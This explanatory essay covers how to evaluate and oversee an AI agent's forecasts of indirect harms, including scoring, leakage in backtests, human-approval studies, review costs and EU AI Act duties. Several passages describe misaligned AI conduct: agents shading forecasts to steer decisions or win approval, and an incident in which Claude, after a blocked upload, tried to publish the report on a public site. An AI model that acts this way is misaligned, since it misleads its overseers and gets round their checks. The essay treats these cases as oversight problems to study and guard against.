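Rare and common effects need separate scores. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance, where lower scores are better. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the others scores 0.125. One that has no skill on the rare events but is moderately good at the others scores about 0.1. A company that combined forecasts of monthly storage use and serious failures into one score could therefore choose an agent that is poor at predicting serious failures.

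The overseer should also check whether a warning identified the right danger. Zhao and colleagues take all the actions that were risky or that the model called risky, and measure how often the model named at least one rule that the action broke. If an agent warns about a privacy breach when the actual problem is a missing backup, the warning still raises its recall but could lead the reviewer to check the wrong thing.

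### False alarms and harms too rare to observe

A detector can have good error rates and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 1% of them, or 100, are harmful. The detector has 80% recall, so it flags 80 harmful actions and misses 20. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, so it also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless actions. Of the 1,070 alerts, 80, or 7.5%, are correct.

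Catching more harms would barely change the share of alerts that are right, which would reach only 9.2% even with perfect recall. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise that share to 45%, because most alerts come from the much larger group of harmless actions. An overseer therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate precisely, since a small change in it can add hundreds of cases to a reviewer's workload.

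Tests often include a larger share of harmful cases than ordinary work does, so that there are enough to measure recall. The precision measured in such a test will be higher than in ordinary work. If half the test cases were harmful, the same detector would be right in 89% of its alerts. The overseer should take the recall and false-alarm rate from the test and recalculate precision with the real base rate.

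A test with no failures can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose an agent makes 300 deletions and none causes harm. If the true rate of harm were 1%, the chance of seeing no harm would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the test makes a rate much above 1% unlikely, but a rate of about 1% is still possible, which would mean about 100 harmful deletions in 10,000. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 deletions without harm.

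This calculation assumes that the deletions are independent and that the company waits long enough to see any harm. If all 300 folders belonged to one careful team, they would provide much less evidence about the rest of the company. If the deletions happened last week, they would provide almost no evidence about the yearly report.

### Separating near from distant effects

An agent may forecast tomorrow's effects well and next year's badly, so the storage company should score the agent's 30-day and 400-day forecasts separately. The company should wait until a forecast's date has passed before scoring it, because counting unresolved cases as harmless would make the agent's long-range warnings look like false alarms.

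Ni and colleagues found a forecasting error that a test of only the shortest horizon would mostly have missed. In their trading data, prices were more likely to change over longer periods. Models working from instructions alone overestimated the chance that a price would stay the same, and the error grew with the horizon. A small model that the researchers trained on three different horizons gave probabilities that matched how often prices stayed the same.

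The company should also record how each forecast was made. Zhao and colleagues compared asking a model directly about a later action with asking it to predict each step leading up to it. For one model on office tasks, the step-by-step method was more accurate overall at the sixth action but caught fewer of the risky cases.

The other division is by how much the effect depends on other people. In the Diplomacy test, Qwen3-8B with only its own player's orders scored 1.8% in movement phases and 40.0% in the other phases, for an overall score of 20.8%. The overall score describes neither kind of phase well, and it would change with a different mix of phases.

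An overseer could sort the storage agent's forecasts into three groups by how they depend on other people. The amount of space freed hardly depends on anyone else. Whether a program fails depends on what one team has already set up, and whether teams start keeping private copies depends on choices they haven't made yet. The overseer can also give the agent the other teams' plans for some forecasts and withhold them for others. If the plans greatly improve accuracy, the agent's main problem is missing information, which a more capable model may not fix.

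Dividing the data into too many groups leaves too few harmful deletions in each to measure recall well. If 1,000 deletions fall evenly into nine groups and 2% are harmful, each group will contain about two harmful deletions. The overseer may have to combine several years of records before comparing recall between groups.

### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

So far, these scores show whether harm followed a deletion, not whether the deletion caused it, and the company's logs alone cannot settle that.

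A randomized trial can estimate the effect of a group of deletions, though not of any single one. Suppose the agent proposes deleting 400 folders, and the company considers all the deletions safe enough to allow. The company deletes 200 folders chosen at random and keeps the other 200 for a year. Because the choice was random, the two groups should be alike on average apart from the deletion. If linked programs fail for nine of the deleted folders and three of the kept ones, the estimated effect is 4.5% minus 1.5%, or 3 percentage points. A forecast of a 3-point increase would look accurate, but attributing all nine failures to the deletions would appear to overstate their effect.

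Chance could still explain much of that gap. With groups this small, the data are consistent with anything from no effect to an increase of about 6 points. The company would need about 500 folders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 1.5% to 4.5%, and nearly 4,700 in each for an increase from 0.5% to 1%. Trials are therefore practical for common effects but seldom for very rare ones.

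A company can also keep a permanent holdout, a random share of eligible folders that the agent never touches. This makes slow effects easier to find, since the two groups keep diverging for as long as the holdout lasts. It can also reveal effects that nobody forecast. If teams whose folders the agent deleted make more help-desk requests of any kind than teams whose folders were held out, the company has reason to look for a cause.

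Both methods fail if the deletions also affect the folders the company kept. A team that loses one folder may start copying all its files, including those in the holdout. The comparison would then not show this change in behavior, because it occurred in both groups. Choosing teams at random instead of folders reduces this problem, but a company with 20 teams then has only 20 units to compare, which makes the result less precise.

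Randomization can also help measure false alarms, which the company can't detect if it obeys every warning. The company could hide the folders from a random 10% of blocked deletions for a year without erasing them. If nobody asks for a folder and no program needs it, the warning was probably a false alarm.

### When forecasts influence the choice

Scoring becomes harder when an agent forecasts the consequences of several options and the company chooses one based on those forecasts. Only the chosen option has an outcome to compare with a forecast, so the agent can sometimes score better by steering the choice than by forecasting honestly.

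In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a manager who must hire one of two software developers. The current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. The manager pays experts for improving a forecast but can check only the forecast for the developer who gets the job. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and pays the expert nothing, because the forecast for B was already right. If the expert claims that B is likely to be late, the manager hires A, pays the expert for improving the forecast for A, and never finds out that the claim about B was false.

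The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that the problem also arises with a single forecaster. Suppose an agent believes that clean-up plan A has a 60% chance of meeting its savings target and plan B has a 5% chance, and the company will adopt the plan with the higher forecast. If the agent is honest, the company adopts A, and the agent's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If it instead gives A a 0% chance, the company adopts B, and the expected score is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The agent gets a much better score by steering the company toward a plan that will almost certainly fail, because its failure is easy to predict. Training on such scores could produce this behavior even if nobody wanted it.

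The company can fix this by giving every option some chance of being selected and dividing each option's score by that chance. If it adopts the recommended plan 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time, the other plan's score is multiplied by 1/0.05, or 20. On average, each plan then contributes its full score, since 0.05 × 20 and 0.95 × (1/0.95) both equal 1. An honest agent can expect a total error of 0.24 + 0.0475, or 0.2875. If it forecasts a 0% chance for A, the expected error for A rises from 0.24 to 0.6 and the total rises to 0.6475, so the agent no longer gains by lying.

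Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that when several experts contribute in turn, the decision maker can reward honesty about every option only by giving each option some chance of being chosen. The same holds for a single expert, with rare exceptions. They point out that the decision maker may therefore have to take the option it likes least.

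This rules out the method for dangerous actions. If one option is to delete the only copy of the payroll records, giving it a 5% chance would destroy the records in about one such decision in 20. At 0.1%, it would still destroy them in about ten of 10,000 decisions, and each of those outcomes would count 1,000 times, so a single one could outweigh the rest of the agent's record. Random choice can also be hard to accept in less extreme decisions, and *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) mentions construction projects and loans as examples.

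A better scoring rule cannot remove the need for random choice. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that when the decision maker takes whichever action looks best, no proper score can strictly reward accuracy about the actions not taken. The company could instead reward the agent for how well the chosen action turns out. That would give the agent a reason to recommend the best option, but not to state accurate probabilities.

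Competition between forecasters may offer another solution. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that if two or more forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss, they have no incentive to influence which action the decision maker takes. The decision maker can then get honest forecasts and always choose the best option. The experimental evidence so far comes from a simple artificial environment. Two copies of one model might also share mistakes, which competition would not reveal.

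An agent may have another reason to distort its forecasts if it benefits from approval. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows how to allow for this with a higher approval threshold. Under the Brier score, an agent that reports a chance of success r when it believes p receives an extra penalty of (r − p)² on average. Suppose the company wants to approve deletions with at least an 80% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.01 to the agent on the same scale. The agent can then exaggerate by up to 0.1 before the penalty exceeds the benefit of approval, because 0.1² is 0.01. If the company requires a report of at least 90%, an agent that believes 80% breaks even by reporting 90%, but one that believes 75% would lose more than it gained. The company therefore approves the right deletions even though the reported probabilities are too high.

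The method works much less well when the company needs near-certainty. If it wants at least a 99% chance of success, an agent that believes the chance is 99% can exaggerate only to 100%, which lowers its expected score by 0.0001. When approval is worth 0.01, even an agent that believes the chance is 90% can claim certainty without a net loss, so no threshold separates safe deletions from risky ones. A logarithmic score avoids this limit because its penalty for claiming certainty and being wrong is unlimited. Under either score, the company has to know how much the agent values approval, which may be hard to measure in a trained model.

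### Testing on past events

A forecast about the next 400 days takes 400 days to score. To get results sooner, researchers often ask models to forecast events that have already happened, using only information from before those events. The company could do the same with deletions from three years ago, whose slow effects have had time to appear. The main danger is that the model has information that reveals the outcome.

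Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in 2025 that includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could know the answer only if it was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had similar problems. Questions written from later news reports can contain subtler clues. On one set of such yes-or-no questions, even weak programs were right more than 80% of the time.

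Search engines can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020. The top results were about American politics, although most people did not connect that date with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another may have predated 2020, but the search engine probably ranked it highly because of what happened later.

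The event's outcome may also be in the model's training data. Developers state when a model's training data ends, but Paleka and colleagues found signs that these dates are unreliable. They recommend testing on events from after the model's release, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date.

Careful screening can reduce leaks. Wang and colleagues had a language model check whether each web page was public before the forecast date, without showing it the question or the answer. The model withheld 16% of about 302,600 pages. When the same model reviewed 3,087 pages with more effort, it found later information in 14 that it had previously passed. Without search, the best model did only slightly better than answering 50% every time, which suggests the models did not remember the outcomes. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions in their first release were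 written with the outcomes visible.

Company records can reveal outcomes in similar ways. A folder that someone restored from a backup probably caused trouble when it disappeared. An instruction page may contain a warning an employee added after a failure. If the testers draw their cases from incident reports, the agent may learn that every unusual folder in the test is dangerous to delete. They should instead draw a random sample of all past deletions and give the agent a copy of the system saved before each one.

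With a large archive, this test is one of the few quick ways to measure forecasts of rare, slow effects. But the archive leaves out harms that nobody traced to a deletion, and it has no record of what would have happened if people had deleted the folders they kept. If employees deleted only the folders they considered safe to delete, the test will also be easier than the agent's real work.

### Testing in a simulator

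In a simulator, the tester can create rare cases. The company could copy its storage system and make 50 of 1,000 folders necessary to some program, without telling the agent which ones. If the agent flags 35 of the 50, its recall is 70%. In live use, the company might wait years for 50 harmful deletions and still not find them all.

The tester can also see slow effects sooner by moving the copy's clock forward and running the yearly report immediately. The tester can then start again from the same saved copy, keep the folder, and see whether the report still fails. This directly shows what difference keeping the folder makes, at least for the programs in the copy.

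Such a test measures recall only for the kinds of harm that the tester thought to include. An agent might find every planted link between programs and folders but miss a legal duty to keep records, and the test would not detect this if the tester had not included such a duty. The test also cannot measure how often harm occurs in practice, because the tester chose the number of dangerous folders.

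Simulated people are an even weaker substitute, as shown by the Diplomacy plans that failed in the real game. A simulator built from the same model as the agent may share the agent's mistakes and so confirm its wrong forecasts. The simulator can help test whether a program needs a file, but it provides little evidence about whether a team will lose trust in the storage system over the next two years.

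### Checking whether forecasts agree

An overseer can find some errors without waiting for outcomes, because related probabilities must be consistent. The chance that a program fails within 30 days cannot exceed the chance that it fails within 400 days. If a failure of the yearly report counts as harm, the chance of some harm cannot be lower than the chance of that failure. The chances of harm and no harm must add up to 100%.

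Forecasting systems often break these rules when they answer each question separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built on GPT-5.1 that could search for information. When asked about an event and its opposite, the system gave probabilities whose sum was typically about 22 percentage points away from 100%. For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the sum was typically off by about 47 points.

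Checking forecasts for contradictions works even for an effect that may not appear for ten years, because contradictory forecasts cannot all be right. But the check does not identify which forecast is wrong, and forecasts that agree can all be wrong. For example, an agent that gives every deletion a 5% chance of harm and a 95% chance of no harm is consistent, even if it cannot tell a folder that is dangerous to delete from an empty one.

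Making forecasts consistent can reduce their accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model with no special training reconcile the forecasts, all the contradictions disappeared, but the Brier score became about 4% worse. A model they trained to examine the reasoning behind each forecast removed most of the contradictions and improved the Brier score by about 9%. Without that reasoning, the improvement was less than 3%. If an agent gives a higher chance of failure within 30 days than within 400, the overseer should therefore ask for the reasons behind both figures before changing either.

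## Which decisions to give to people

Having a person approve an agent's actions does not by itself correct the agent's forecasts, though it is the usual remedy for actions that might cause effects the agent has forecast badly in tests. People have also forecast indirect effects poorly in most fields where anyone has checked, and a reviewer often knows only what the agent reports. If the storage agent wrongly reports that no program uses a folder, a reviewer with no other source can only accept the mistake or refuse on a hunch.

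Approval therefore helps only if the reviewer knows something the agent does not, can find it out, or has authority the agent lacks. The reviewer also has to pay attention, and recent evidence on whether reviewers do is discouraging.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

In the largest recent test, most people approved a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, its programming agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that reads each proposed action blocked 89% of the same commands.

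The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers usually do. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent needs fewer interruptions. Its users approve 97% of permission prompts in real work, but that figure does not show whether they review the prompts carefully, since most concern harmless commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company should not treat it as evidence of trust.

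Poor approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

People blocked actions more often in a study whose prompts described each action in plain words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the higher rate to the wording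 alone, and participants had little time to tire over only 18 prompts.

Some harmful actions look harmless even when described plainly, because earlier steps make them harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the breach.

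They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
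| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the data were consistent with anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the breach depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with or without that statement. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

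Experts can also make mistakes because they rely too much on an AI system's advice, a tendency called automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

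Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments of tissue with AI support. They switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, which corrected 29 assessments and made 38 wrong. Those 38 give an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is lower partly because the denominator includes cases where the AI was right. Under time pressure, the experts did not give in to the AI more often, but their errors were larger.

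*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also did, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six, where many participants were online workers with no stake in the result. A company should therefore choose reviewers who know the system and would suffer if it failed, although the radiologists show that expertise alone is not enough.

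The reviewers in these experiments had to recognize a dangerous command, an action outside the task, a broken instruction or a wrong medical rating, and most of the evidence was in front of them. None of them had to foresee an effect five weeks away. They would probably do worse with the yearly report, which would not appear in any prompt unless the agent had already thought of it.

### What people can add

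A person can have the authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf. Suppose the agent correctly forecasts that moving some files will slow the design team's searches by ten seconds. Someone still has to decide whether the design team should put up with the delay, and a manager responsible for both storage and design can make that decision. The employee who gave the agent its task may have no more authority over the design team than the agent does, so approval has to come from someone responsible for the people who would bear the harm.

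People can also take responsibility afterward. If the yearly report fails, someone has to explain the decision to the reporting team, repair the damage and change the rules. A company can discipline a manager who approved a reckless deletion, and a manager who knows this has a reason to check before approving one. But it would be unfair to blame a reviewer who had thirty seconds, an unreadable command and no real power to refuse, and naming that reviewer as the responsible person would protect the company's reputation more than its data.

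People also have the advantage of local knowledge. An employee may remember that the finance team runs an unusual program every January, even if nobody wrote it down. Some systems now let people supply such facts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person, who can change the details of an action or add context before it runs. This uses the person's knowledge better than only asking them to approve or reject the action.

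Finally, a person can ask the people affected what they will do. An action can change how others behave. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle at an intersection, where other road users respond differently depending on whether it waits, creeps forward or accelerates. In the Diplomacy tests, most of the error came from not knowing what the other players would do. Asking would probably remove some of that error in an office, but no study has tested this directly. The Diplomacy researchers gave the models the orders that players actually issued, whereas colleagues may answer carelessly or change their minds.

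An agent could send such questions itself. A person is more useful when the answer requires negotiation. If a manager asks the reporting team to copy the figures it needs by Friday and the team agrees, the company can rely largely on that commitment instead of a forecast of what the team will do.

### Four questions for sorting decisions

The evidence suggests four questions for deciding which actions need a person's approval, though nobody has tested them together as a procedure.

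1. **Can the company undo the action?** The answer should cover the effects as well as the action. A shop can restore an old price but may not get back the customers who left.
2. **How many people or systems does it reach?** If the effects stay within the work of the person who gave the task, that person can accept the risk. Otherwise, the decision belongs to someone with authority over the others affected.
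3. **Does its effect depend on how others respond?** If so, the agent's forecast deserves less weight, and someone should ask the people concerned.
4. **Would anyone notice harm in time?** "In time" means while the company can still undo the action. If backups last 30 days and the report fails on day 35, the deletion is in practice irreversible.

A person should approve an action in advance if the company could not undo it or would not notice harm in time. Otherwise, the agent can act alone if the effects stay within the requester's own work. If such an action affects other people or depends on their responses, the agent can start on a small scale, and a person can decide whether to extend it.

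| Action | Can the company undo it? | Reach | Depends on others' responses? | Would anyone notice harm in time? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | Yes, if the system keeps old versions | The author | Hardly | Yes, when the author rereads it | The agent |
| Deleting shared data | Only while a backup lasts | Every team that uses the data | Partly | Often not | The data's owner, after asking those teams |
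| Changing a price for all customers | The price, but not all its effects | All customers | Almost entirely | Sales figures react quickly, loyalty slowly | The manager responsible for prices |
| Contacting outsiders | No | The recipient and anyone they tell | Yes | Often not | A person, except for routine messages approved in advance |

The classification depends on the setting as well as the action. Editing a draft can do harm if the system publishes every change automatically, or if colleagues are already copying figures from it. Deleting shared data would need much less approval if the company kept backups for 400 days, because the yearly report would then fail while the folder could still be restored.

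The price change shows why customers' responses matter. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers who each pay $20 a month, and an agent proposes charging $22. If nobody leaves, monthly revenue rises from $200,000 to $220,000. If 5% leave, it rises to $209,000, but if 15% leave, it falls to $187,000. The break-even point is a loss of about 9% of customers, so if the agent forecasts 5%, revenue will fall if that forecast is too low by more than about four percentage points. The manager can find out whether large customers are already considering a rival, or try the price on a few customers first.

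Messages to outsiders need care because they often look helpful. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the assistant make a call that nobody had asked for, to confirm a flight with the airport. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. A rule for "contacting outsiders" should distinguish between kinds of message, such as a delivery confirmation to an existing supplier and an offer to a new customer.

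Rules set in advance do not help if they only postpone the decision. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 40% of all excessive actions, while the group that reviewed every action blocked about 60%. The reason for the difference is unclear, and Yan compared whole designs rather than single features. A company can avoid part of the problem by using "ask" only when the reviewer has something specific to find out, and choosing "allow" or "never" for the rest.

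A refusal should cover the outcome as well as the particular command. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to reach the same goal after a refusal. In an incident Anthropic describes, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check stopped it. If a reviewer refuses to let the storage agent delete a folder, the refusal should also rule out overwriting the folder's contents or letting it expire.

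### What review costs

The detector in the earlier example flagged 1,070 of 10,000 actions, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. If the 10,000 actions happen in one day and each alert takes three minutes to review, reviewing all the alerts takes 53.5 hours. That would occupy nearly seven people for eight hours each without a break.

If reviewers recognize 60% of the harmful actions they see, roughly the rate at which Yan's participants blocked excessive actions, reviewing every alert would stop 48 harmful actions a day. At $50 an hour, the work would cost $2,675 a day, or about $56 for each action stopped. That is worth paying if a typical failure costs $4,000, but not if it costs $30. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about 11 a day, at roughly $245 each.

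Reviewers would also refuse some harmless actions. With the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, reviewers would stop about 140 of the 990 harmless actions among the alerts.

The company has at least two options that require less review. It could review a random 10% of the alerts, or ignore the detector and review all actions in certain classes, such as deletions of shared data and price changes. Suppose those classes contain 200 of the day's actions, including 40 of the 100 harmful ones.

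| Method | Actions reviewed | Hours at three minutes each | Harmful actions seen | Stopped at 60% recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 1,070 | 53.5 | 80 | 48 |
| Random 10% of alerts | 107 | 5.4 | About 8 | About 5 |
| Whole classes | 200 | 10 | 40 | 24 |

A random sample is a poor safeguard because the company still has to allow or block the actions behind the other 963 alerts. Allowing them all would let about 72 harmful actions run, while blocking them all would also stop about 891 harmless ones. The sample is useful instead for estimating how often the detector's alerts are right. Finding eight harmful actions among 107 alerts suggests that between about 4% and 14% of all alerts are right, and a week of samples would narrow that range.

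The company should also sample the 8,930 actions the detector did not flag, since 20 of them are harmful. On average, a reviewer would have to examine about 450 of these actions, taking more than 22 hours, to find one harmful one. Sampling can therefore show whether the detector misses many harmful actions, but it is a slow way to find individual misses.

Reviewing whole classes stops fewer harmful actions in total, but more than twice as many per hour of review. It also covers the harmful actions in those classes that the detector missed, about eight if its recall there is the usual 80%. If the company chose the classes using the four questions, they should include most of the harm the company could not reverse. The reviewer could spend ten minutes on each action, long enough to message the affected team, and still finish in about 33 hours.

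These comparisons assume that reviewers stay equally alert, which favors the longest list. A person who reviews alerts for eight hours sees 160, and more than two-thirds come after the fiftieth, when Anthropic's testers caught very little. Suppose recognition falls to 20% when people review all 1,070 alerts but stays at 60% for 200 actions. Reviewing everything would then stop 16 harmful actions, and reviewing the selected classes would stop 24. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly finds that sending more actions to a person can make the whole system less safe. Because its results come from a model, they do not show how many actions it would take for this to happen with real reviewers.

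### Keeping reviewers effective

Reviewing a plan may work better than reviewing each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans over taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people read plans. A plan also presents the steps together, so reviewers can see when individually harmless steps would combine to cause harm.

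Refusing should be as easy for a reviewer as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If a reviewer can approve with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse, the company should expect too many approvals.

The reviewer should also make a forecast before seeing the agent's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They argue more broadly that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight requires, and they recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue, and preserving their knowledge of the work. An employee who never cleans up storage by hand will gradually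 forget which teams use which folders, and will then have little to add to the agent's forecast.

A company can test its reviewers by planting harmful requests that cannot run, as Anthropic did. If reviewers approve most of them, their approval provides little protection. Five requests are too few for a useful estimate, because a reviewer who catches three of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

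### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for hiring or credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, while one that cleans up ordinary office storage probably would not.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing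 faces at a distance, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organizations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission's *Article 26*). A junior employee who is not allowed to refuse an action would not meet that standard.

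Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organizations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure. The assessment must describe:

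- how, for how long and how often the organization will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how people will oversee it
- what the organization will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer must report the results to the authority that supervises the market and update the assessment if circumstances change. This is a duty to forecast, and many of the relevant harms are indirect. But Article 27 does not require anyone to give probabilities or to compare the assessment with what later happens. A deployer could therefore meet the duty with the kind of vague forecast that environmental auditors found hard to check.

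None of these duties applied as of early December 2026. Under a law amending the Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they start on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The impact assessment is required only for Annex III uses, so that duty starts on the earlier date. For most systems already on the market by the relevant date, the duties apply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The first of them appeared in October 2026.

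It is also unclear how anyone will judge whether oversight works. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. A reviewer who knows about the bias may still give in to it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from checklists to expensive trials. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button, but it would take a trial to learn whether people press it when they should.

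### The case for less human approval

The strongest case against human approval is that it places a heavy burden on users and prevents little harm. It slows work down because a user whose agent keeps asking for permission cannot start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out. Approving many actions also tires users, who stop paying close attention to what they approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. AI systems also now forecast many public events about as well as the best human forecasters.

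Anthropic's experiment is the most direct evidence for this view. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Adding a human reviewer would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them could explain part of that gap. A company might still do better to spend 53.5 hours a day improving backups than reading alerts.

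Users seem to be moving in this direction. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people with 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than new ones. Interrupting works well for mistakes a user can see happening. It would not protect the yearly report, because nothing looks wrong until five weeks later.

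This case is convincing for frequent, reversible actions, where review is tedious and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker for delayed and indirect effects. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, so the experiment shows that software recognizes such commands better than bored people do. It doesn't show that software can forecast how a team will react to a deletion. Models often missed risky later actions in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, and they were poor at anticipating other players in Diplomacy. People might do no better with the same information, but they can often get more by asking. Anthropic itself still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

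Better forecasts would weaken only part of the case for human approval. If the storage agent's 400-day forecasts proved more accurate than those of an employee who knows the system, the company should stop asking that employee to second-guess them. It would still need a person to decide whether the reporting team should bear a 3% chance of losing the yearly report.

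## Limiting harm from effects nobody foresaw

If nobody has thought of an effect, it will not appear in the agent's forecast or in the prompt a reviewer sees. The company can still limit the damage with five safeguards, applied in this order:

1. Narrow permissions limit what the agent can change.
2. Backups let the company reverse a change.
3. A staged release applies the change to a small part of the system first, and extends it only if nothing goes wrong.
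4. Monitoring looks for signs of harm, and stop conditions chosen beforehand determine when to halt.
5. A review afterward finds out why the harm occurred.

None of these requires correctly forecasting a particular effect, but each relies on a more general assumption, such as one about how soon harm will appear, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

### Narrow permissions

An agent can directly damage only what it has permission to change, so the storage company could let its agent work on one team's folders for one afternoon. It could also let the agent move folders to a holding area but not erase them.

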